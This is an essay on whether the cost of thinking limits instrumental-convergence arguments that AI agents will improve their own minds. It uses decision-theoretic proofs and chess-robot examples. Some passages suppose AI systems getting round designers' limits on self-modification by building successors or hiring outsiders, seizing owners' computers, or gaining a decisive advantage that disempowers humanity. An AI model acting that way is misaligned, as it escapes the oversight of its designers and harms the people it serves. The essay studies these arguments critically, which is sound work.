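# Does the Cost of Thinking Undermine the Case That AI Agents Will Seek to Improve Their Own Minds?

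## The claim that capable agents will improve their own thinking

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to adopt some of the same means. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to bring about a goal, whether a person, a company or a machine. For example, someone who wants to sail round the world and someone who wants to endow a library both have reason to earn money. Writers on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that capable machines would likewise have reason to stay switched on, acquire resources and improve their own minds.

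The case for improving one's mind looks like the strongest on that list. Better reasoning and more accurate beliefs help with nearly any task, so nearly any agent seems to have a reason to get them. But thinking takes time, energy and hardware that the agent could otherwise use to pursue its goal directly. How far a capable agent would go depends on whether further improvement would help its goal more than using those resources directly.

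### Goals, means and expected utility

An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. An instrumental goal is convergent if it is useful for so many final goals that we would expect many different agents to pursue it.

The argument borrows its picture of an agent from economics. The agent has a utility function, U, which gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's own goals. It also has probabilities, P, for what each action would lead to. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

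EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

A rational agent in this sense takes the action with the highest expected utility. Saying that it "wants" to do something is shorthand for saying that it calculates that doing so has the highest expected utility.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) describes a chess robot whose utility function counts only games won against good players. Suppose it has ten games to play against one opponent and must choose an opening. A sharp opening wins seven of the ten if the opponent has never studied it, and two if the opponent has. A quiet opening wins five either way. The robot thinks the two cases equally likely, so it expects 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.5 wins from the sharp opening and 5 from the quiet one, and it chooses the quiet one. If it could find out beforehand whether the opponent had studied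 the sharp opening, it would play that opening only when the opponent hadn't, and could expect 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 6 wins. The robot therefore has a reason to seek this information, which is worth one extra expected win, even though its utility function doesn't mention facts about opponents.

### Omohundro's argument

In *The Basic AI Drives*, a conference paper published in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The drive to self-improvement is near the top of the list, and several of the others follow from it.

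Omohundro (2009) gave the reasoning most plainly in *AGI-08 Talk*, his talk on the paper that March. He argued that a powerful system can change its own software and hardware as well as the world, and that such a change affects everything the system does afterwards. If it makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns to learn faster, it will have "better performance forever", so it will be strongly motivated to look for such changes. Omohundro (2007) had put the point even more strongly a few months earlier, in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*. Because self-improvement makes every future action more effective, he said, any AI will be under "a tremendous pressure to self-improve". He did not think designers could easily block this, since a system without access to its own code might build a second system to run the improved version, or hire outsiders to act for it.

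Another part of the argument concerns rationality. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ever ending up better off by its own standards. Economists have proved more generally that an agent whose choices do not fit any utility function and set of probabilities is open to losses that bring it nothing in return. Evolution and market competition remove such weaknesses only when some rival is already exploiting them. Omohundro argued that a machine that can inspect its own design could also find and repair weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.

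But he attached a condition. The machine has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". He mentioned this only briefly in a ten-minute talk, but the same idea runs through his other work. At Stanford he took up the worry that an agent which thinks about what to do must also think about how to think, and so on without end. He answered that the regress stops because at some point acting has a higher expected utility than thinking further. He also described a "resource balance principle". If two programs share a fixed amount of memory, the best split is the one at which a little more memory would speed up both by the same amount. At any other split, moving some memory from one program to the other would be a gain. He applied the rule to every resource inside a system, including the time it gives to learning and to proving theorems.

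Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, estimated how much computation it would take to find the perfectly rational action by brute force. With S possible sensations, A possible actions and N time steps, the search takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N operations. For ten of each, that is 10²¹ operations, or more than 30,000 years on a machine that performs a billion operations a second. Real systems must therefore approximate, and the best a designer can do is build the system that comes closest to the rational action with the computing power it has. Omohundro did not think this weakened his conclusion much. He expected that less powerful systems would still be driven to gather resources and improve themselves until they could act on the drives they began with.

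### Bostrom's version and its exceptions

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) restated the argument more cautiously. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people have an instrumental reason to file a tax return, he observed, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He argued that some instrumental goals would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and so "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

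Cognitive enhancement is one of his five examples, and he argues for it in three sentences. Better rationality and intelligence tend to improve an agent's decisions, which makes the agent more likely to achieve its final goals. He therefore expects many types of intelligent agent to seek enhancement and, for similar reasons, many kinds of information. A footnote defines the value of information in the standard way, as the expected result of the best decision made with it minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. In the chess example, that is 6 − 5 = 1 win.

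Most of the passage that follows is about exceptions, where an improvement is useless to the agent. Bostrom's example is a person whose beliefs break the rules of probability. Someone who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance of a dry day will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker who sells both collects $1.20 and pays out exactly $1. Philosophers call this a Dutch book and often cite it as a reason to keep one's beliefs consistent. Bostrom thinks it gives no strong general reason to do so. An agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that never bets, loses little by leaving its beliefs inconsistent and saves the effort of fixing them. Omohundro's self-improving machine, by contrast, looks for weaknesses that no one has yet exploited, but it too does so only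 when the resources required are acceptable, which makes the difference between the two views smaller.

An agent may also have little need for intelligence and knowledge of its own if it can get good judgement elsewhere, such as from reliable expert advice.

If knowledge and intelligence take time and effort to acquire, or need more storage and processing, an agent also "might prefer less knowledge and less intelligence". If studying its opponent used up the time for two of the ten games, the chess robot would play the other eight with a 60% chance of winning each. It would expect 4.8 wins, fewer than the 5 it would expect from playing all ten without studying. If studying used up only one game, the robot would expect 5.4 wins and ought to study. Bostrom's own example is the larva of the sea squirt, a small marine animal, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently,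 and digests part of its brain.

He also mentions a few rarer cases, such as an agent whose final goals include not knowing something, or one that benefits from ignorance when dealing with others. He says all these reasons often apply to humans.

Bostrom follows the exceptions with a special case that points the other way. An agent with fairly unbounded final goals can always use more of what it values. If it were in a position to become the first superintelligence, a mind far beyond the human level, it might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and could then shape the future of life from Earth and of all the matter and energy within reach. Bostrom concludes that such an agent would place "a very high instrumental value" on cognitive enhancement. He does not work out how high, or whether stakes of that size could justify any sacrifice, however large, for a more accurate decision.

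### What counts as improving one's thinking

Omohundro and Bostrom both move quickly between activities that cost different amounts and pay off in different ways. Cognitive self-improvement covers any step by which an agent makes its beliefs or its reasoning better, and it comes in three main forms:

- Thinking longer about one problem. The chess robot searches another move ahead before it plays. The benefit goes mostly to the decision at hand, and the robot must pay again at the next move.
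- Gathering information. The robot studies its opponent's old games. What it learns helps with every decision that turns on the same facts, for as long as the facts hold. Omohundro lists better sensors, trade and spying among the ways a machine might do this, and he treats it as part of acquiring resources, apart from self-improvement proper.
- Changing the reasoner for good. The robot rewrites its search algorithm, or moves to faster hardware. It pays once, and every later game benefits.

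Omohundro's "forever" applies only to lasting changes. In 2013 he explicitly contrasted these with ordinary uses of resources. An efficiency improvement uses resources once but brings benefits over the lifetime of the system, so it yields more the earlier it is made. This reasoning does not apply to an extra hour spent on one chess move, because the value of that hour ends with the game. An agent could therefore have excellent reasons to rewrite its search algorithm once without having any reason to ponder every move until its clock runs out.

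### Four claims of different strength

"Capable agents will want to think better" can mean several things, and support for a modest reading is not support for a bold one. In rising order of strength, the claims are these:

1. Usefulness: better cognition would help the agent to achieve its final goals.
2. Pursuit: the agent will in fact take steps to improve its cognition.
3. Priority: the agent will put such steps ahead of most other uses of its resources.
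4. No limit: the agent will go on improving its cognition as long as any improvement is possible.

Omohundro and Bostrom both claim that improving its own thinking is generally useful to an agent, though Bostrom names exceptions. Omohundro also claims that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system will pursue such improvement, while Bostrom claims this only of many types of intelligent agent.

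It is less clear whether Omohundro and Bostrom accept priority. Omohundro sometimes writes as if he did, for instance when he says that a machine facing barriers to self-modification would devote all its efforts to getting round them. But his resource balance principle implies the weaker claim that an agent will put a resource into self-improvement only while the next unit does more for its goal there than it would elsewhere. Bostrom accepts something close to priority for an agent that could become the first superintelligence, and does not extend it to agents in general.

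Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom claims that agents will improve their thinking without limit. Omohundro's self-improving system aims at the best behaviour "for its level of resources", so its improvement has a limit that changes with those resources. Bostrom uses the word "unlimited", but about physical resources. Together, the two ideas can look like an argument for endless cognitive improvement, since an agent that gathers resources without end could keep turning them into computers. Bostrom comes near to saying this. He imagines a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet and harvests distant matter to build machines that calculate ever better ways of using what is at home. He thinks this might continue indefinitely, even with steeply falling returns, because additional resources would also keep getting easier to obtain.

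Bostrom states the condition outright in another example. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them and then check repeatedly that there were 32, each time removing a little more doubt. It would keep checking as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. Bostrom introduces the case on the condition that there is "no relevant cost" to the agent. If checking does have a cost, the example is no reason to expect the agent to check forever.

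The fear that machines might surpass people does not depend on the no-limit claim. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would then design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers examined this argument alongside an extreme version in which the process has no end. If each generation of machines takes two years of its own subjective time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, the generations take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, and infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule this out, but adds that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so a process that ends at those limits could still end far beyond us. Even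 a process that stopped after 25 rounds of 10 per cent would multiply the starting level of intelligence almost elevenfold, on whatever scale one measures it.

Good's argument, as Chalmers reconstructs it, concerns what machines would be able to do, not whether they would do it. Chalmers counts "disinclination" among the things that might prevent an intelligence explosion. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that capable agents would have a motive to improve themselves, and the cost of thinking bears on how strong that motive is. To dispel the worry, it is not enough to show that a rational agent would stop improving itself at some point; it would have to stop before it got much beyond the human level.

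## Why free information cannot hurt an ideal agent

The chess robot expected to win one more game in every ten if it could learn, for free, whether its opponent had studied the sharp opening. With different numbers, it would still have had no reason to refuse, because free information has zero or positive value to an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its final goal. I. J. Good, the statistician who wrote about the intelligence explosion, proved this in a three-page note in 1967. His theorem is the closest thing to a mathematical foundation for the claim that capable agents will seek more information.

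Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had posed ten years earlier. Suppose you are considering a bet on a horse called Eclipse. You could estimate its chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from everything you know about the race. Both calculations may be correct, and Ayer's puzzle was why you should prefer the second. Good answered that fuller evidence leads to better bets on average. Others had reached this result before him. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a close forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and L. J. Savage proved a version in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics. Frank Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, had sketched a proof in a note he wrote in the 1920s and never published.

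### The formula and the proof

An agent must choose an action *a* without knowing which state of the world *s* is the true one. If it chooses at once, it takes the action that looks best on its present beliefs, and it can expect

V(without) = max_a Σ_s P(s) × U(a, s)

Suppose it can first make an observation that will have exactly one of several results *e*. It will then choose the best action in the light of that result. Averaged over the results it might get, it can expect

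V(with) = Σ_e P(e) × max_a Σ_s P(s | e) × U(a, s)

The value of information is V(with) − V(without).

To see that this is never negative, write g(a, e) for Σ_s P(s) × P(e | s) × U(a, s), which is the part of an action's expected utility that comes from the cases where the result is *e*. Since P(e) × P(s | e) = P(s) × P(e | s), the two quantities become

V(with) = Σ_e max_a g(a, e)

V(without) = max_a Σ_e g(a, e)

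Let a\* be the action the agent would choose without the observation. After any result e, the best action is at least as good as a\*, so max_a g(a, e) ≥ g(a\*, e). Adding these inequalities over all the results shows that the average of the maxima is at least as great as the maximum of the averages, so V(with) ≥ V(without).

Intuitively, an agent can always ignore what it learns. If it does a\* regardless, it does as well as it would have without the information. Learning also lets it switch to another action, which it does only when it expects to gain. The information has zero value if one action is best, or tied for best, after every possible result, and positive value otherwise.

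The theorem is about what the agent can expect before it looks, so a true observation can still leave it worse off. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 units whatever the weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so this person would stay in. If they learned, correctly, that it isn't raining, they would expect (14 + 6)/2 = 10 from going out, and they would go. If it then turned out to be windy, they would get 6 instead of the 8 they would have had without the information. Finding out whether it was raining was still a good idea beforehand, because it raised the expected result from 8 to ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 8 = 9⅓.

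### What a fallible scout is worth

The chess robot had perfect information, which is rare. Suppose instead that a scout reports whether the opponent has studied the sharp opening, and that the report is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not the opponent has. As before, the sharp opening wins seven games if the opponent hasn't studied it and two if they have, the quiet opening wins five, and the odds that the opponent has studied are even.

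| Scout's report | Chance of this report | Expected wins, sharp | Expected wins, quiet | Robot plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not studied" | 0.5 | 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6 | 5 | Sharp |
| "Studied" | 0.5 | 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 3 | 5 | Quiet |

With the scout's report, the robot expects 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5 wins, compared with 5 without it. The report is therefore worth half a win, the most the robot should give up for it. If hearing the report used up one of the ten games, the robot would expect 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95 wins and should decline the report.

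If the scout is right only 55 per cent of the time, the sharp opening averages only 0.55 × 7 + 0.45 × 2 = 4.75 wins even after an encouraging report. The robot therefore plays the quiet opening whatever the scout reports, and the report is worth nothing. The 80 per cent scout's report is also worthless if the robot starts out 90 per cent sure that the opponent has studied. An encouraging report then raises the chance that the opponent hasn't from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent. That is a large change, but the sharp opening is the better choice only when the chance is above 60 per cent.

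Ramsey proved the result with a graph, and the same method works for the robot. Let p be the probability that the opponent hasn't studied. The robot's best opening gives it an expected 5 wins or 2 + 5p, whichever is greater, so a graph of expected wins against p is flat up to p = 0.6 and then climbs to 7 at p = 1. The 80 per cent scout's report moves p from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8. A straight line between those two points on the graph passes through 5.5 at p = 0.5, half a win above the graph, and this gap is the value of the report. The 55 per cent scout's report moves p only to 0.45 or 0.55, where the graph is flat, so it adds no expected wins.

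Ramsey assumed that the agent could adjust its actions by any amount, however small, as when someone decides how much money to put into a venture. The graph then curves everywhere, so any relevant information is worth something. This is the closest the theorem comes to the no-limit claim, since such an agent would always have something to gain from one more relevant fact. But the gains soon become tiny, because on a smooth curve the gap shrinks roughly with the square of the change in belief. A fact that moves the agent's beliefs a tenth as far is worth about a hundredth as much.

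### Sources that every agent ranks alike

Good compared having an observation with not having it, while the statistician David Blackwell compared one observation with another in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), which Pettigrew names as the standard reference in economics. His theorem is that source A is at least as valuable as source B to every decision-maker, whatever its goals and prior beliefs, exactly when one could produce B's reports by adding random noise to A's.

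For example, reversing one in three of the 80 per cent scout's reports at random leaves ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.2 = 60 per cent of them right. Anyone with the better scout could add this noise privately and then act as they would with a 60 per cent scout, so the better scout can't leave them worse off. The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if no noise will turn source A into source B, B is worth more for some decision.

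Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. Suppose a cautious scout reports "not studied" for half of the opponents who haven't studied, and never for one who has. A lenient scout reports "not studied" for all the opponents who haven't studied and for half of those who have. The cautious scout is worth half a win to the robot, and the lenient one is worth a quarter of a win. But to a second robot, which wins only three games in ten with the quiet opening, the cautious scout is worth nothing and the lenient one is worth a quarter of a win. The second robot prefers the sharp opening unless it is fairly sure that the opponent has studied, and only the lenient scout's reports can make it sure enough.

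Where Blackwell's ordering applies, it resembles a claim of instrumental convergence. Even without knowing what an agent wants, we can predict that it will have no reason to prefer the noisier of two free sources. The agent may not care much which one it gets, though, because "at least as valuable" allows for both sources being useless to it.

### Agents with random goals

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, connects Good's theorem with convergence. He draws an agent's utility function at random to represent complete ignorance of its final goals. He assumes only that the draw favours no outcome over another in advance, rules out no pattern of preferences, and almost certainly produces an agent that cares about something. The resulting "random agent" maximises expected utility and picks at random between options that it ranks equally.

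Suppose the agent must choose between an option with some feature, such as more information, and an option without it. Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence:

- Weak: a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option with the feature as the one without.
- Strict: it is more likely to choose the option with the feature.
- Absolute: it chooses that option with probability 1.

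Each must hold for every way of drawing the goals that meets his conditions.

He then compares options by the lotteries they leave open, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. If one option leaves open every lottery that another does, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it, and strictly more likely if it also adds new lotteries. Absolute convergence requires the new lotteries to surround the old ones, so that any agent, whatever it wants, can shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

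Free information never shrinks the set of lotteries available to an agent, because an agent that has looked can still do whatever it would have done without looking. Suppose one closed box contains an apple and another a pear, and the agent may take either box or leave with nothing. Without looking, it can get an even chance of apple or pear, or it can leave. After a free look, it can also get the apple for certain or the pear for certain. If we set ties aside, a random agent has a one-third chance of liking each of the three outcomes best. It will look if its favourite is the apple or the pear. If it would rather have nothing, it will leave whatever it sees, so it is indifferent to looking and looks with probability ½. The probability that it looks is therefore ⅔ + ½ × ⅓ = ⅚, which is a case of strict convergence without absolute convergence.

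Tarsney concedes that real options are rarely related in this way, because nearly every choice closes off something. He denies that this makes the result trivial. His result supports the first of the four claims about capable agents, usefulness, and it also supports pursuit when the information is free. It can't establish priority, which concerns how an agent ranks competing uses of a resource, because free information uses no resources.

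### What the proof takes for granted

The formulas for choosing with and without the observation use the same U(a, s), so they assume that looking costs nothing. Good stated this assumption explicitly. He also applied his theorem to the use of evidence one already has, treating a look through one's own records as a kind of observation. Torsell reports that Good recommended this only "provided that the cost is negligible".

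The agent must also update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, then choose the best action, and know beforehand that it will do both. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm into his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment reveals. The prisoner would do better to skip the experiment.

A less fanciful failure occurs when the possible results overlap. Pettigrew describes a case with four equally likely states, which we can picture as positions 1 to 4 around a dial. A glance tells the agent only that the hand is at its true position or one of the two next to it. The agent may bet that the position is odd, or that it is even, gaining 4 if it is right and losing 6 if it is wrong. Before looking, it would refuse both bets. If the hand is at 2, the agent learns that it is at 1, 2 or 3, concludes that an odd number is twice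 as likely as an even one, bets on odd and loses 6. It also loses 6 at every other position. Everything it learned was true, but Good's proof requires that exactly one of the possible results be true in each state.

The observation must also leave the world unchanged. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by striking it, which uses it up. The result can also fail when the observation changes only the agent. Schwarz (2021), in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography but would choose the biography after finding out who the villain is, so the reader does better to choose without that information.

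Finally, the argument holds only if nobody else reacts to what the agent knows. Bostrom notes in passing that the standard model assumes agents are not transparent to one another. If the robot's opponent saw it consulting a scout and trained harder as a result, the free report might leave the robot with only four wins from the quiet opening instead of five.

Someone else can make free information harmful just by predicting whether the agent will gather it. In another of Schwarz's cases, a reliable predictor has put $2 in a white box if she foresaw that you would not look out of the window, and $1 in a black box if she foresaw that you would. You think the two equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box and expect $1. If you do look, you will conclude that she foresaw it and take the black box, which by your present estimate is worth 50 cents. So you should not look, although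 looking is free and the weather doesn't affect the money.

That verdict relies on causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it would cause. Evidential decision theory also counts what the act would be evidence of, and Skyrms argues that Good's theorem fails for agents who follow it. Suppose a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she foresaw that you would take that box alone, and an open box beside it holds $1,000. You may look inside the closed box before choosing, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who look. An evidential agent knows that after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw. Since taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty, the agent would refuse to look, even though looking is free.

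Few machines will ever meet a predictor like these. But every real observation takes some time or energy, and an agent with competitors can expect them to watch what it does.

### Why the theorem covers evidence but not thinking

Thinking can't help the agent in Good's proof. The laws of probability, in their usual form, require a probability of 1 for every logical truth, so an agent that obeys them already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. A chess robot like this would know from the rules alone whether White can force a win, so searching another move ahead would teach it nothing and have zero value under the formula. Real machines gain from searching because they don't know everything that their beliefs imply. Good's theorem therefore applies directly only to gathering information, not to thinking longer or permanently changing the reasoner.

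One way to extend it is to treat reasoning as a kind of observation. Pettigrew takes this idea from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who allowed a rational agent to be unsure of logical truths until it had worked them out. Suppose a student wonders whether the formula "if p, then if q then p" is true in every case. There are four cases, and each could be true or false, so there are 16 possible patterns, and the student gives each a probability of 1/16. Only one pattern makes the formula true in all four cases. As the student checks them one by one, the probability of that pattern rises to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and finally 1. Each step rules out possibilities, just as an observation does, and the student can calculate beforehand what the step is worth.

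Skyrms extends Good's theorem to any later opinion, whether it comes from an experiment, reflection or a sudden insight, as long as the agent now trusts that opinion. This means that if the agent supposes it will later give a claim a probability of 70 per cent, it must give the claim 70 per cent on that supposition now. Ulysses fails this test because he expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe but doesn't take that as evidence that they are, so he arranges not to hear it. An agent that expected long reflection to lead it into mistakes would have the same reason to avoid reflection. Tarsney counts any mental improvement that lets an agent get more out of the evidence it has as a form of information, but he does so by assuming that each action, averaged over everything the agent might conclude, still leads to the same lottery as before.

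Even with that trust, the whole process of thinking has to be free and end in a decision. Skyrms imagines an agent that always has another free piece of information available and can put off its decision for any finite time. Each time, accepting the next piece before deciding looks at least as good as deciding at once. An agent that always accepted would never act, and would be worse off than if it had chosen at the start.

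## The objection from cost

Real observations take time and energy, and so does thinking about them. According to the objection from cost, a rational agent therefore stops improving its cognition once a further improvement costs more than it is worth. The argument runs as follows:

1. Thinking and gathering information use resources that could serve the agent's goal in other ways.
2. A rational agent buys more thinking or information only while the expected gain exceeds the cost.
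3. The gain from a further unit shrinks as the agent's decisions become more accurate, while the cost of a further unit does not fall to nothing.
4. So the agent stops at some finite point.

The third premise needs some care because gains don't always shrink from one step to the next. Suppose the chess robot can consult several scouts, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of being right about whether the opponent has studied the sharp opening. One scout's report is worth 0.5 wins, as before. Two reports are worth 0.58, three 0.74, four 0.78 and five 0.86. The third scout adds twice as much as the second because a third report can break a tie. But no number of scouts can be worth more than perfect information, which is worth one win. If each scout cost 0.05 wins, 20 of them would cost that much. The argument therefore needs a limit on the total gain and a positive minimum cost for each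 step, but it doesn't need gains to shrink at every step.

Anyone who expects machines to think using almost no resources denies the first premise. Hardly anyone denies the second, which just applies expected utility to thinking. The replies from high stakes and from a long future raise the maximum gain, either because one decision matters enormously or because what the agent learns will serve many later decisions. The reply from compounding self-improvement is that the minimum resources required could fall, since a better mind may need fewer to find the next improvement. One can also accept the whole argument and answer that a finite stopping point could still lie far beyond the human level.

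### Valuable to have and rational to pursue

Bostrom argues that cognitive enhancement would help agents with many different goals, and infers that many agents are likely to pursue it. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow calls this a bad inference. He writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he might well fail. To predict whether a machine will seek cognitive enhancement, we need to know how much the enhancement would help, how much time and other resources the attempt would take, how likely it is to fail, how bad failure would be, and what else the machine could do instead.

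Gallow thinks that talk of incentives hides this gap. "The machine will be incentivised to improve itself" can mean that the machine would benefit if it succeeded, or that it would be rational for the machine to try. The first claim is fairly easy to show, but predicting the machine's behaviour requires the second, which is harder.

His clearest example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Enhancing its own cognition first would be irrational, because that would delay the milk.

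The example doesn't rule out all thinking, though. Suppose the usual route takes 20 minutes, and half a minute with a map has a one-in-four chance of turning up a route that is four minutes shorter. Looking at the map takes half a minute and saves a minute on average, so the machine should look, but it shouldn't spend a week rewriting its route-planning software. The milk example is therefore good evidence against the claims of priority and no limit, but not against the claim that thinking is useful. It also depends on the machine running the errand only once. If the machine had to fetch milk every day for 30 years, a week's work that cut a minute from each trip would save about as much time as it took.

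Gallow also doubts that more options are always an advantage, which some writers assume when they define power as having more options. More options take longer to deliberate over, so it can be rational to prefer a short list that someone else has drawn up. In the proof that free information can't hurt, an extra option never makes an agent worse off, because the agent finds the best option without effort. But if the chess robot needs a minute on its clock to assess each opening, learning of 30 more gives it half an hour's work. The robot could very quickly decide to ignore them all. The extra openings become a problem when one of them is probably worth playing and the robot can't tell which without assessing them.

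### How far an agent would go

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis in the same way, into two claims he calls Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. The first is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. He points out that agents usually have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of other people.

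Gallow doesn't try to become a billionaire because of the time it would take, whereas Thorstad doesn't rob a bank because of the damage to other things he cares about. Similarly, a machine that wanted to cure diseases and also to respect its owners' decisions would count seizing their computers as a loss, however much better it could think with them. The bank robbery example hardly applies to a machine with only one goal, which has nothing else to damage, though such a machine would still have to spend time.

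Thorstad then asks how far agents would pursue such things. Most people sometimes pursue money, but far fewer rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. The argument that power-seeking machines will cause a catastrophe depends on what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would pursue such things far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He is writing about power, but cognitive self-improvement has a similar range, from reading a manual to buying a faster processor to turning a planet into computers. We can be confident that a capable agent would do the first and still have no idea whether it would want to do the last.

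He also mentions, without pursuing it, a doubt about whether AI agents will behave like maximisers of expected utility. If they don't, the objection from cost is weakened too, because its second premise assumes that they do.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, reaches the question of degree from another direction. He asks what it means for an action to promote a goal, and argues that it can do so only in comparison with some alternative. On the version of this view that uses probabilities, doing A rather than B promotes a goal if

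P(goal achieved | A) > P(goal achieved | B)

Acquiring extreme amounts of resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but agents will rarely face that choice. They will more often choose between extreme and moderate amounts, and the extreme amount often does not promote their goals any further. Sharadin gives the example of wanting a stick of gum from the corner store, which he is as likely to get with $1 as with $1 million. Similarly, ten minutes of planning may promote a goal compared with none, but a year of planning does not promote it any more than ten minutes does.

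The objection from cost needs a comparison with an alternative, because an agent that could think for longer could nearly always do something else instead. Probabilities alone won't produce a stopping point. More money makes even someone with $1 million very slightly more likely to get the gum, since the price may have gone up. Bostrom's paperclip maker likewise becomes a little surer that it has 32 paperclips each time it counts them. Such tiny gains don't justify much effort, but we can see that only by comparing their size with the cost. Sharadin asks only whether an agent has reasons, not how strong they are, though he suspects that reasons to go to dangerous extremes would usually be very weak.

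### What a cost is

People have suggested to Gallow that resources, technology and cognitive enhancement would cost a superintelligence much less than they cost us, and so it would be more willing to seek them. He replies that "a cost is something you don't want", so assuming that a machine's costs are low means assuming something about its desires. Bostrom himself holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. Gallow argues that anyone who accepts this thesis should be sceptical of armchair claims that costs fall as intelligence rises.

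We can test this by separating the price of thinking from its cost. The price is the hours, joules and memory it uses, which depend on hardware and algorithms and not on what the agent wants. The cost is what the agent's goals lose when those resources are gone. Let V(R) be the expected utility of the agent's best plan when it has resources R and its present mind, and let V⁺(R) be the same for its improved mind. If the improvement uses up an amount c, then

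cost = V(R) − V(R − c)

gain = V⁺(R − c) − V(R − c)

The agent should improve its mind if it gains more than it gives up, that is, if V⁺(R − c) > V(R). If studying its opponent uses up two of its ten games, the chess robot gives up 5 − 4 = 1 win and gains 4.8 − 4 = 0.8, so it shouldn't study. If studying uses up only one game, it gives up 0.5 wins and gains 0.9, so it should. If an agent likes or dislikes thinking for its own sake, we have to include that in the comparison.

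Gallow is right that the size of the cost depends on what the agent wants. A robot with nothing useful to do while its opponent ponders a move can think during that time at no cost. But we can often tell that thinking will have some cost without knowing the agent's goal. If an agent could use more time or energy to advance its goal, spending them on thinking has an opportunity cost, whether the goal is to make paperclips, calculate digits of π or deliver milk. The usual argument that machines will want resources rests on the same fact, that resources are useful for almost any goal. So anyone who accepts that argument must also accept that thinking has a cost for almost any agent without resources to spare.

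Opportunity cost gives a firmer reason than the orthogonality thesis for doubting that the cost of thinking falls as agents become more capable. Suppose a machine makes one paperclip an hour and needs ten hours to solve a design problem, so it gives up ten paperclips to solve it. A second machine, ten times as fast at both tasks, solves the problem in one hour and also gives up ten paperclips. The opportunity cost falls only if greater capability speeds up thinking more than it speeds up the work that thinking displaces. This may well happen when the work is physical and slow, but it depends on the technology and doesn't follow from intelligence alone.

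Four kinds of cost are worth keeping apart, because they respond differently to progress:

- Direct expense is the energy, hardware and fees that go into an improvement. Better technology can bring it down a long way.
- Delay lowers the value of some goals even when the agent has no other use for the time. The milk is late whether the machine spends the hour planning or standing still. If there is a deadline, an hour's thinking may cost an hour's output, and if there is none it may only postpone all the output by an hour. To charge for both would be to count the same hour twice.
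- Storage and processing costs continue after the learning is over. Knowledge takes up memory, and the agent may have to search through it at each later decision, including the many decisions for which it is useless.
- Danger is a cost when an agent can find something out only by trying it. A trial may damage the agent or destroy an opportunity for good, and faster hardware reduces the danger only if it lets the agent learn the same thing more safely, for example by simulation.

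### Do Gallow's models include self-improvement?

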